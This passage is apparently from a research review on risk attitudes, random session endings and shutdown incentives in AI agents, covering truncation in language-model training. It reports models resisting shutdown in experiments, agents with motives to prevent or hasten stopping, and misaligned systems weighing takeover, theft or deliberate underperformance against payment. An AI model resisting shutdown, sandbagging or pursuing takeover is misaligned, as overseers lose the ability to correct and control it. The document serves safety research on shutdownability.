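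They propose two remedies for an agent acting on behalf of someone who bears the full loss. One is to reward outcomes that never accompany the harmful one. In the example, the assistant gives up the extreme answer if the value of the neutral outcome of asking for more detail is raised from 1 to more than 9, and the designer can limit this bonus to low budgets. This works because asking shares no outcomes with the extreme answer. Without such an alternative, they cannot guarantee that a suitable bonus exists. The other remedy is to lengthen the horizon by a number of steps roughly proportional to the value of the session divided by the safer action's advantage in survival.

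They argue that a larger penalty for the harmful outcome would have no effect because the loss is capped. This is true in their model, but a trainer who writes the reward function can often leave the final loss uncapped. On the last step, the extreme answer would then be worth its true mean of 4.5, so the agent would give the moderate answer, which is worth 7. The agent would still be cautious in long sessions, because it would lose future reward if the session ended.

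Their model has a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly. It shows incentives that a real agent may face, but not how strongly a trained neural network would respond to them.

### Motives to prevent or hasten an ending

In the running example, an agent may have reason to interfere with stopping, either to make the session more predictable or to make it longer. The table shows the most reward it would give up for each of three changes. A negative number means it would give up that much to avoid the change.

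| Change | Reward +1, risk-neutral | Reward +1, β = 0.1 | Reward −1, risk-neutral | Reward −1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the random length with exactly ten steps | 0 | 2.81 | 0 | 20.3 |
| Halve the hazard to 5% | 10 | 4.14 | −10 | −∞ |
| Start a fresh random session after this one ends | 10 | 7.19 | −10 | −30.3 |

With positive rewards, risk aversion gives the agent an incentive to make the length of its session predictable but weakens its incentive to avoid being stopped. Making such an agent more risk-averse will therefore reduce some kinds of interference and encourage others. With negative rewards, risk aversion strengthens the agent's incentives both to make the length predictable and to be stopped.

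*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a result by Martin and colleagues for the extreme case in which every reward is negative except for a zero in the shutdown state. An optimal agent that knows its environment then shuts down as soon as it can. The terminal value of zero was harmless when the agent couldn't affect when its session ended, but now it matters whether ordinary rewards are above or below zero. In the running example, subtracting 2 from every reward turns an agent that would give up some reward to continue into one that would give up some reward to stop.

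Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that such preferences lead to interference under fairly general conditions, and Thorstad (2026) sets out the argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. The main assumptions are that its preferences are transitive, that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, that it plans by looking ahead, and that it doesn't care about touching the button as such. The agent then prevents the pressing if it prefers what follows when nobody presses the button, and presses the button itself if it prefers what follows a press. Entropic utility satisfies these assumptions, so risk aversion can change how much the agent would give up to interfere, but it removes the motive only if the agent happens to value both outcomes equally.

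Other work tries to estimate how common the motive to survive is by counting reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar considered an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to states that it never visited in training. If γ is close enough to 1, any reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that opposes it by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward of a state that the agent can keep returning to. When there are many such states, most reward functions oppose shutdown. Thorstad objects that they treat every reward function that fits the training data as equally likely, although trained systems carry over what they have learned to similar situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier argument by Turner and colleagues, arguing that an agent's behaviour under most rearrangements of its values is weak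 evidence of how it will behave under the values it has.

Thorstad also argues that a request to stop gives the agent information, because people usually have a reason for making one. In the running example, this could mean that continuing leads to a total of −100 with probability p, and otherwise to the usual random session. A risk-neutral agent prefers to stop if p is above about 1 in 11. For a risk-averse agent with β = 0.1, the threshold is about 1 in 43,000. Risk aversion can therefore make an agent much more willing to stop when asked, if its reward includes the harm and it treats the request as evidence of danger.

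### Agents that are neutral about session length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing the motives to interfere altogether. Its agents would have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the full course of a session. Such an agent prefers six coins to five in a ten-step session, but has no preference between any ten-step session and any one-step session. It differs from an agent that is risk-neutral about session length, which in the running example still wants a longer session on average.

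A POST agent has no preference between a short session and a long one, but it cannot be indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between a short session with one coin and a long one with five, and also between the same short session and a long one with six, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two long sessions, but it prefers the one with six coins. A POST agent must therefore violate completeness, one of the four standard axioms of expected utility. No utility function of total return can represent its preferences, whatever the function's attitude to risk.

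Thornley proves that POST and other conditions together imply a property he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of different session lengths. In the running example, the agent would give up nothing for any of the three changes in the table, because interference would use up resources it could have turned into reward at each length, and it places no value on changing the chance of reaching each length.

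The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), gives the agent a series of runs and reduces the reward for lengths it has already chosen. In a simplified version, the agent chooses between a short and a long run and cannot remember its earlier choices. The reward for each run is the share it collects of the coins available at that length, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier run of the same length. If the agent collects all the available coins in each of ten runs, its total reward is about 6.5 if it always chooses the same length and averages about 8.0 if it picks a length at random each time. The best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as many coins as possible in every run.

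Researchers score the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, which is highest when all lengths are equally likely. Usefulness is the average number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have expected to collect at the length it chose. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in gridworlds, small maps divided into squares, and found that the agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

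Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and language models. Their gridworld agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. They then tested four language models on a different kind of problem, in which a model could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. The paper reports that the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower in models trained with the method than in models fine-tuned with a conventional reward. In a follow-up test where the models had little to gain from interfering, it was 17 to 27 points lower. These results suggest that the training carries over to some extent to problems unlike those it used, but written answers to test questions are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it could really prevent its own shutdown.

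### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse when a longer session would be useful. In one of his examples, a gridworld session lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more steps and collect an extra coin. A conventional agent learns to press the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time and would do the same if the longer session offered a thousand extra coins. Both agents get a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday sense of usefulness.

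Thorstad notes that the loss in coins has no upper limit. The proportion lost is limited, since with two equally likely lengths the agent gives up at most half of what the better length offers, though with ten it could give up nine tenths. It loses nothing on decisions that don't affect the length of the session.

Whether such training is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad considers the evidence limited. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. After an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind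 found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. The three models that resisted most date from 2025, and none of the tasks involved serious harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a more capable agent would do with more at stake.

Neutrality also applies to endings that nobody wants. A delivery robot that ignores the probabilities of different session lengths has no reason to make a detour to recharge, because a flat battery would only shorten its session. A designer could avoid this by counting only a deliberate shutdown as the end of a session. A robot with a flat battery would then still be in its session but receiving no reward, so it would have a reason to recharge but still no reason to resist an operator who wants to shut it down.

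## Training language-model agents whose runs are cut off

Which interruptions count as the end of a session also matters for language models. Their runs often stop because they reach a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual training loop in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The model makes several attempts at each task, a checker scores them, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. On reasoning tasks, a run may bring no useful feedback until it reaches a final answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected return is the probability of finishing correctly before the session ends.

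### One reward at the end

Suppose an agent can use a method that always solves a problem if it gets five steps, or submit a guess at the first step that is right 60% of the time. The method succeeds only if the session continues four times. If the session continues after each step with probability γ = 0.9, the method succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and beats the guess. With γ = 0.85, the probability is only about 0.52 and the guess is better. The two are equally likely to succeed when γ is about 0.88.

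Changing the agent's attitude to risk in total return would not change either choice. The total return is 0 or 1, so an agent that succeeds with probability p has expected utility U(0) + p[U(1) − U(0)]. This rises with p for every increasing U, so risk-averse and risk-seeking agents rank policies identically. CVaR can create ties in this ranking but cannot reverse it. For example, the average of the worst half of outcomes is 2p − 1 if p is above one half, and zero otherwise.

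However, a recursive objective can reverse the ranking. With nested CVaR over the worst half and γ = 0.85, the 15% chance of ending at each step counts as 30%, so the five-step method has a value of 0.7⁴, or 0.24. The guess's 40% chance of failure counts as 80%, so its value is 0.2. The agent now prefers the five-step method, even though it is less likely to succeed, because doubling four separate 15% risks reduces the value less than doubling a single 40% risk.

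An agent with a single final reward is not neutral about session length either. On the five-step task, it does better with a session of exactly ten steps, which guarantees success, than with a coin toss between one step and nineteen, which succeeds half the time. On a task that needs fifteen steps, it does better with the coin toss, which still succeeds half the time, because a ten-step session always fails. The agent in the running example was indifferent between these two sessions because each step earned the same reward.

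Random ending can also slow learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the average of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Gholipour and colleagues note that if every attempt in a group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With γ = 0.9, a method that always works but needs thirty steps finishes about 5% of the time, so about two thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

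### Caps that exist only in training

A truncation, unlike a termination, is a cut that the trainer makes when the task could have continued. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues analysed the difference for game-playing and robot-control agents in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They argue that if the time limit is part of the task, the agent should see how much time remains. If the limit exists only to vary the agent's training experience, the algorithm should credit the agent with the reward it could still have earned.

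The credit comes from bootstrapping, which means using the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, v̂(s′), in place of rewards it has not yet seen. The learning target for the current state is then:

target = r, at a real ending
target = r + γ v̂(s′), otherwise, including at a training limit

Here γ is the ordinary discount factor. The common mistake is to use the first line at a training limit as well.

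Suppose a trainer resets the running example after ten steps, although deployed sessions have no such limit. The true value of a session is 10 at every step. An agent that can't observe the time and treats each reset as a real ending would learn a value of about 6.5, as if the hazard were 15% instead of 10%. It would then accept a sure 8 in place of the session. This mistake would look like risk aversion, but mislabelled data would be the cause. Bootstrapping at the reset restores the value of 10.

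Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and episodes stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a true ending and could not see how much time was left always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. An agent that could see the time left stayed put when both goals were out of reach. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the more valuable goal, which is the best plan without a time limit.

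Letting an agent see the time can be harmful if the limit is not real. In another of their examples, an agent can jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step. With a fixed limit, it should jump on the last step, but if the session continues after that, the losses keep accumulating. Similarly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before its 300 steps ran out. With bootstrapping, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later reported significant improvements from the same correction, particularly on tasks where the agent often reached the limit.

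Language-model training has the same problem, but the remedy is harder to apply. PPO's value network could supply the missing estimate, but GRPO has no such network, so the trainer must choose a score for each unfinished run. *PAEC* (2026) capped responses at 3,072 tokens because of limited computing power. The cap cut off about a tenth of responses early in training, and the paper acknowledges that it may implicitly discourage long answers. Discouraging them is appropriate if the deployed model will have the same cap, but not if it can think for longer.

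### Scoring an unfinished run

The score of an unfinished run is a terminal value, D, which can be set in several ways. The table applies six of them to the earlier choice with γ = 0.85, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. It assumes that an answer forced after n steps of the five-step method is correct with probability n/5, that partial credit is 1/5 per step, and that half of interrupted runs can resume.

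| Treatment of an unfinished run | Five-step method | One-step guess | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.52 | 0.60 | guess |
| Score −1 | 0.04 | 0.60 | guess |
| Exclude it from training | 1 | 0.60 | method |
| Force an answer and score it | 0.74 | 0.60 | method |
| Give partial credit | 0.74 | 0.60 | method |
| Resume half the time | 0.73 | 0.60 | method |

**Zero or negative reward.** Scoring interrupted runs zero makes interruption exactly as bad as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than no answer. A negative score makes interruption worse than a wrong answer. With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the five-step method when interrupted runs score D = 0, but switches to the guess once D falls below about −0.16. If interrupted runs and wrong answers both score −1, the agent prefers the method again, because only the relative scores matter. GRPO also removes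 the difference in scale, so scoring all failures −1 has practically the same effect as scoring them all 0.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training mathematical reasoning models with a score of 0 for truncated responses, which gave those responses negative advantages. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40% of responses were unfinished at first. Training initially raised accuracy by reducing that share, and accuracy among finished responses began to improve only after about 100 steps.

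*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with a common setting, PPO favours shorter responses when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. The algorithm averages the loss over all the tokens, so a longer response dilutes a penalty. A trainer who penalises every failure could therefore lengthen wrong answers and make more of them reach the length cap.

Many trainers exclude unfinished runs from the update by setting their advantage to zero. A run that scores exactly the group's average also has an advantage of zero, so exclusion treats an interruption as an average result. If the average covers only finished runs, training increases the share of finished runs that are correct. For the five-step method, that share is 1 even if the session almost never lasts long enough to finish it, so the hazard does not affect the agent's choice. Exclusion also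 favours running into the cap over giving an answer that is probably wrong.

Excluding truncated responses from training is nevertheless popular, and for good reason. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, punished truncated responses by default, but this also penalised sound reasoning that was merely long. Excluding these responses made training more stable and improved performance. The system also offers a softer, length-dependent penalty, which encourages shorter responses even when the model would finish in time.

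Later results suggest that the best choice depends on how tight the cap is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that exclusion helped in the first training stage, where the cap was about 8,000 tokens, but penalising overlong responses worked better in the last stage, where it was 32,000. The model trained with the penalty wrote shorter answers and still did better with 64,000 tokens allowed in testing, particularly on coding. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) likewise found that exclusion helped substantially at 8,000 tokens but lengthened responses at 20,000.

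Bootstrapping offers an explanation. If the cut is a truncation, the ideal score is the chance that the run would have ended with a correct answer. Under a tight cap, many unfinished runs are on course to be right, so the group's average may estimate that chance reasonably well. Under a generous cap, the runs still going are more likely to be off track or repeating themselves, so a score of zero is closer to the ideal.

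*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tried a compromise for coding models that excludes only some of the responses that reach the cap, and never those with incorrect answers or repetitive endings. Excluding more of the eligible responses made outputs grow faster, end up closer to the cap and become less diverse. It also made performance peak earlier, but at a lower level. Excluding 30% of the eligible responses made outputs grow about as fast as excluding all of them.

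**Forced answers and partial credit.** If an agent must answer from incomplete work when it is interrupted, it is rewarded for having something useful ready at any time. In the table, this makes the five-step method better at γ = 0.85, and the 0.74 is the actual probability that the user gets a correct answer.

Under partial credit, the agent earns the same 0.74 on average but finishes correctly only 52% of the time, less often than if it had guessed. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, give partial credit in a way that normally avoids this conflict. They extract intermediate results from a reference solution and reward each part of a run for the new results it reaches. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching all of them, so a run that takes a shortcut loses no credit.

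They prove that this reward has the same optimal policies as a reward for the final answer alone if some policy is certain to reach the answer. Such a policy earns the maximum score under both rewards. When runs end at random, there is generally no such policy, because even a perfect method may run out of time. The two rewards can then favour different policies, as the table shows. A trainer could avoid this conflict by taking back the credit from any run that ends before the answer, but that would also remove the benefit for failed runs, which Fu and colleagues deliberately keep. On very hard maths problems, their method improved models that could make no progress with a reward for the final answer alone.

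**Resumption.** If the system saves an interrupted run and continues it later, the interruption only pauses it. When half of interrupted runs resume, the effective continuation probability rises from 0.85 to 0.925, and the five-step method succeeds 73% of the time. If every run resumes, interruptions only delay the result. A trainer would then have to wait for that result or estimate it, because scoring each interrupted part as a failure would teach the model to hurry for no reason.

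### Training with random token budgets

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models to give good answers whenever their thinking stops. Their work was partly motivated by the idea that online services could interrupt requests at busy times and resume them later, reusing the computation already done. Their training objective does not include resuming.

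Let P_j be the probability that the budget is b_j tokens, and let A_j be the model's accuracy when it must answer after at most b_j tokens of thinking. The objective is

P₁A₁ + P₂A₂ + … + P_m A_m

This is the expected score over random budgets, with a forced answer at each interruption. The main experiments used budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. With equal probabilities, the hazard rises from 1/4 at the first budget to 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1, unlike the constant hazard in the running example.

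The algorithm scores every run at all four budgets instead of drawing just one.

1. For each question, the model produces eight lines of reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens.
2. The trainer cuts each one at the four budgets, prompts the model for a short answer, and averages the scores of four sampled answers at each cut.
3. Each reasoning token receives credit for the weighted scores at the cuts still ahead, minus a baseline. The baseline combines the run's own scores at earlier cuts with the average of its group, and relies more on the former as the run goes on.
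4. A separate update trains the model to write answers from incomplete reasoning, with equal weight on every budget.

Subtracting the baseline reduces noise. Once a run contains the correct answer, the baseline predicts its later scores well, so further thinking earns little credit. This makes the model reach correct answers sooner without an explicit length penalty. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, length penalties also shortened the reasoning but reduced accuracy and made training unstable.

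A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on about 40,000 maths problems. The table gives its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, first with the full token budget and then averaged over 32 budgets of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Training | Full budget | Average over budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| New method, full budget only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| New method, longer budgets more likely | 52.6% | 45.6% |
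| New method, equal probabilities | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Most of the gain remains without random budgets. When all budgets are equally likely in training, the new method beats GRPO by 3.0 percentage points on average over budgets, but it is already 1.9 points ahead when it trains only for the full budget. Varying the budget adds the other 1.1 points and lowers performance with the full budget by about 0.2 points. A model with 7 billion parameters also improved, by up to about 5 points when interrupted.

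The objective is still risk-neutral over budgets, because it averages accuracy across them without penalising unevenness. Suppose one model scores 10%, 60%, 70% and 80% at the four budgets, while another scores 40%, 50%, 55% and 60%. If the budgets are equally likely, the first model scores higher on the objective, at 55% against about 51%, even though it fails 90% of the time at the smallest budget. Qi and colleagues note that doing well at every budget is a stronger requirement than maximising the average.

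A designer who wants more even performance across budgets could average the square root of the accuracy at each budget, which would narrowly favour the second model. This objective would be recursive, taking a plain average over the answers at each budget and then a risk-averse certainty equivalent over budgets. The square root would make a difference even though each run scores 0 or 1, because it applies to the chance of success rather than to the score.

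*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises Qi and colleagues for fixing the budget probabilities in advance and using a baseline that ignores how scores at different budgets are related. Its own objective, like theirs, is an expected reward over budgets. None of these training studies uses a recursive or risk-averse objective over random endings, so they provide no experimental evidence on how a language model trained that way would behave.

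### How models respond to interruption

Most models have had no such training. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone interrupts them. The researchers let a model finish its reasoning, then replayed the reasoning up to a chosen point between 10% and 90% of its length and intervened there. The main tests covered three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, on school and competition maths and on programming.

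When the intervention ended the reasoning and prompted for an answer, accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning completed, roughly as it should in an anytime system. But after an early stop on hard problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. This could make the answer up to ten times longer than usual. In programming tasks, the models sometimes continued their reasoning in code comments.

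Because of leakage, a limit on thinking tokens may not limit total computation. Leakage can also make accuracy after an interruption look better than it would be if the run had to end there. Qi and colleagues reduced leakage in training by limiting answers to 128 tokens.

Asking models to answer faster hardly changed their performance on easy tasks but caused a different failure on competition maths and programming, where some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and Wu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to this "panic". A prompting method that encourages brief reasoning did not help. With Qwen3-8B on competition maths, it raised the panic rate from 3.8% to 13.1% when the request came 30% of the way through.

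A third test changed the problem partway through. Late changes reduced accuracy by up to 60%, often because the model doubted that the change was genuine. Adding a sentence that confirmed it was genuine solved this on the easier maths tasks but only partly on the harder ones.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied similar changes in 165 web tasks, where an agent's clicks and edits have lasting effects. They interrupted six models 60% of the way through with a new, corrected or withdrawn requirement. When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) completed about half the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. These interruptions give the model new information but don't end the run, so a model could handle them well and still have produced nothing useful when a run is cut off.

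Wu and colleagues interrupted each run once, at a planned point, and could not properly test closed models because the models' interfaces do not allow intervention in the reasoning. They suggest correcting the failures by training with simulated interruptions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing leakage, panic and self-doubt, but they did not attempt such training.

### Right, wrong and unfinished answers

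Accuracy at a single token cap does not distinguish a model that answers wrongly from one that runs out of tokens. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, separate the two with competing-risks analysis, a method from survival statistics. At each token count, an unfinished response has one rate of finishing correctly and another of finishing incorrectly. The analysis treats a response that reaches the cap as censored, meaning that its eventual result is unknown and not assumed to be a failure.

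They collected ten responses to each of 2,787 maths problems from each of ten model configurations, capping each response at 4,096 tokens. One model's responses to the same question could vary greatly. Asked for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, Qwen3-8B answered correctly after 1,478 tokens in one response and incorrectly after 3,032 in another. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the cap.

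In every configuration, the rate of correct finishes rose early and then declined. For several models, including both versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, a response that was still unfinished eventually became more likely, at any given moment, to finish incorrectly than correctly. This supports giving a low score to runs still unfinished when they reach a generous cap, although the total number of correct answers keeps growing as long as some runs finish correctly.

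Their figures also show what an uncertain budget is worth to a model that maximises its chance of success. The table gives the chance that at least one of five responses is correct within the budget, averaged over the ten configurations.

| Token budget per response | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|
| 256 | 9.1% |
| 512 | 48.3% |
| 1,024 | 81.2% |
| 2,048 | 92.0% |
| 4,096 | 94.4% |

With a guaranteed budget of 2,048 tokens, a model succeeds 92% of the time. With a coin toss between 256 and 4,096 tokens, it succeeds only about 52% of the time, even though the mean budget is slightly higher. When tokens are scarce, the coin toss is better. The model succeeds 9% of the time with a guaranteed 256 tokens, but about 24% of the time with a coin toss between 512 tokens and none. The same risk-neutral objective therefore favors a fixed budget when tokens are plentiful and a variable one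 when they are scarce.

These calculations assume that a model writes the same text whatever its cap, as Jiang and colleagues do when they evaluate smaller budgets from recorded responses. A model that knows its budget could write differently. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version of their analysis with constant rates of finishing. Its average error in predicting whether at least one of several responses would be correct was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the full version. A constant hazard is therefore a poor description of when a model will have an answer, though it may describe when users interrupt.

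The weaker models in the study mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while several stronger ones more often failed by running out of tokens. The best model, Gemma4-31B, was an exception. On held-out problems, it was wrong 2.4% of the time and ran out of tokens only 0.3% of the time. For strong models that tend to think at length, the score for an unfinished run may therefore affect more training failures than the score for a wrong answer. It is uncertain how far this applies to harder tasks, since the study covers only maths problems with a fairly short token cap.

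## Choosing a risk attitude for deployed agents

An interrupted run matters more to the user waiting for it than to the company operating thousands of runs. A designer therefore has to decide whose risk the agent should reduce before making it risk-averse.

### One session or ten thousand

In the running example, an agent that is averse enough to risk in its total return takes a sure 8 over a session that averages 10. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 such sessions that end independently. If every agent plays its session out, the total averages 100,000. The variances of the sessions add up to 900,000, so the total has a standard deviation of only about 950. If every agent takes the 8, the total is exactly 80,000. The operator gives up 20,000 on average, or about 21 standard deviations, to avoid a risk that is very small relative to the total.

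A user with a single session may still prefer the sure 8, since about 52% of sessions earn less than that. But a user who has one session a day for a year and cares about the total is in much the same position as the operator. Those 365 sessions earn 3,650 on average, with a standard deviation of about 181, while taking the sure 8 every day would earn 2,920.

If the reward is transferable, such as credit, the operator can take on the users' risk. It could guarantee each user 9 and let the agents play their sessions out. Every user then gets more than the sure 8, and the operator keeps about 10,000 on average. This doesn't work when the reward can't be transferred, as with a user's own half-written report.

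### A coefficient that fits the scale

Economists call exponential utility constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because an agent that has it makes the same choices however much it already holds. The same is true if its other holdings are uncertain, provided they are independent of the choice. For independent X and Y,

E[e^(−β(X+Y))] = E[e^(−βX)] × E[e^(−βY)]

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −1/β shows that the entropic value of X + Y is the sum of the entropic values of X and Y. The agent can therefore value each independent session separately and add the results.

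This is convenient, but it means that adding sessions never makes the agent less cautious about each one. With β = 0.1, one session is worth 7.19, so 10,000 are worth about 71,900. Such an operator would take a sure 80,000 over a total that is almost certain to exceed 95,000. An agent with square-root utility would swap one session for a sure 9, but it values 10,000 sessions together at more than 99,990 and would refuse 90,000 for them.

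An operator that uses exponential utility therefore needs a coefficient β suited to the total it cares about. If β = 0.1 suits a user with one session, an operator with 10,000 sessions and the same risk attitude relative to its size has β = 0.00001. It values the independent sessions at about 99,996, so it would sacrifice almost no expected return to reduce risk.

### Endings that come together

The averaging works only if the sessions end independently. If all 10,000 start together on one server and end only when that server fails, they all have the same length N, and the total is 10,000 × N. The mean is still 100,000, but the standard deviation is now about 94,900.

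Sessions can also end for both shared and individual reasons. In the middle row below, an outage stops every session with probability 1% after each step. If there is no outage, each session independently ends with probability 9.1%, so it still continues with probability 0.9 overall.

| Endings | Standard deviation of total | Chance of a total below 80,000 | Operator's value, β = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
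| All separate | 950 | practically 0 | 99,996 |
| About a tenth of the hazard in common | 21,200 | 12% | 97,300 |
| All in common | 94,900 | 52% | 71,900 |

An operator with the same coefficient throughout should let the agents play on in the first two cases and take the sure 8s in the third. An agent can't tell from its own session which case it is in, because the distribution of session lengths is the same in every case. To act as the operator wants, each agent would need β = 0.00001 if the sessions end independently and β = 0.1 if they all end together. The operator may find it easier to reduce the correlation, for example by spreading sessions over several servers and staggering maintenance.

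A language model usually serves many users and operators, so no single coefficient will suit them all. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a single model that takes the desired level of risk aversion as an input and can adjust to new levels without retraining, though someone still has to supply the right level. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues tested whether models could match the risk attitudes of different personas. They found that the models made reasonable decisions in simple settings but performed less well in complex ones.

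Developers may also be changing a model's risk attitude without intending to. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and prompting did not remove the added caution. They warn that this caution can discourage worthwhile risks.

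### The case for AI systems that are cautious about resources

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose deliberately training AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power. They want to limit the damage if a system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers could then pay such a system to cooperate.

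Suppose a misaligned system thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe's resources, and would have nothing if it failed. If it is risk-neutral about resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half of everything. Now suppose its utility from wealth w is 1 − e^(−βw), with β = 0.01 per dollar. This utility never exceeds 1, however large w is. Let q be the system's estimate of its chance of taking over, and p its estimate of the chance that humans pay the promised amount x if it cooperates. It cooperates if

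p(1 − e^(−βx)) > q, or equivalently x > (1/β) log( p/(p − q) )

With p = 0.51 and q = 0.5, the payment has to be about $394. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. With p = 0.9, $82 is enough. If p is no higher than q, no payment is enough.

So the system must consider payment more likely than a successful takeover. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this condition may fail for extremely powerful systems. They expect earlier, weaker systems to be less confident of success, and hope to pay those systems to reveal their goals and help make later ones safe. They also recommend that developers make real payments and build a public record of keeping promises, since a system that doubts the offer will not respond to it.

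One argument for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over other kinds of risk aversion is that a system with CARA does not become bolder as it gets richer. Another is that CARA makes training simpler, because a trainer can tell which gamble the system should choose without knowing how much money the system has or expects to receive.

The coefficient β can vary widely, within limits. At β = 0.000001, the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which they think could still be affordable for a very capable system. If β is too high, the system would steal small sums instead of working for larger ones. In their example, it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates at β = 0.01, but by the same formula it would steal if β exceeded about 0.07.

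Thornley and MacAskill argue that this caution need not make a system less useful, because it applies only to the system's own resources. They compare such a system to a hedge-fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose bonus encourages nearly risk-neutral decisions about the fund's money. Payment could also make a misaligned system more useful by giving it a reason not to underperform deliberately. Suppose a task would lower the system's chance of takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral system would require almost 2% of the universe as payment, while the system with β = 0.01 would accept $1.99.

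### Cautious about money, neutral about session length

The online summary of *Risk-Averse AIs* distinguishes this proposal from risk-averse reinforcement learning, in which the agent is risk-averse about return. An agent can be risk-averse about money and risk-neutral about total return at the same time, so the proposal does not require an agent that dislikes short sessions.

One of the proposed training methods, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, produces this combination. An earlier section turned risk-averse preferences into rewards by making each reward a change in utility. This method leaves the rewards alone and chooses payments to match them. If the system has wealth A and earns reward r, the trainer pays it the amount P that satisfies

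u(A + P) − u(A) = c × r

where u is the desired utility of money and c is a small constant. (The full rule includes the training algorithm's discount factor, which we can set to 1 when sessions really do end.) The changes in utility add up to c times the total return, so ordinary training for expected return also maximises the expected utility of money.

In the running example, with β = 0.01, c = 0.01 and no initial wealth, the first step pays $1.01 and the fifty-first pays $2.02, because each extra dollar adds less utility. The hundredth step would require an infinite payment, so the trainer must cap the total reward or choose a smaller c. If c is small enough, the agent still prefers the full session to an immediate reward of 8, although it would turn down many fair bets in dollars.

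If a run's return can take only two values, attitudes to risk make no difference, as in the previous section, so the method cannot teach risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the system bet on its own success, which would create outcomes between those two values.

### Objections to the proposal

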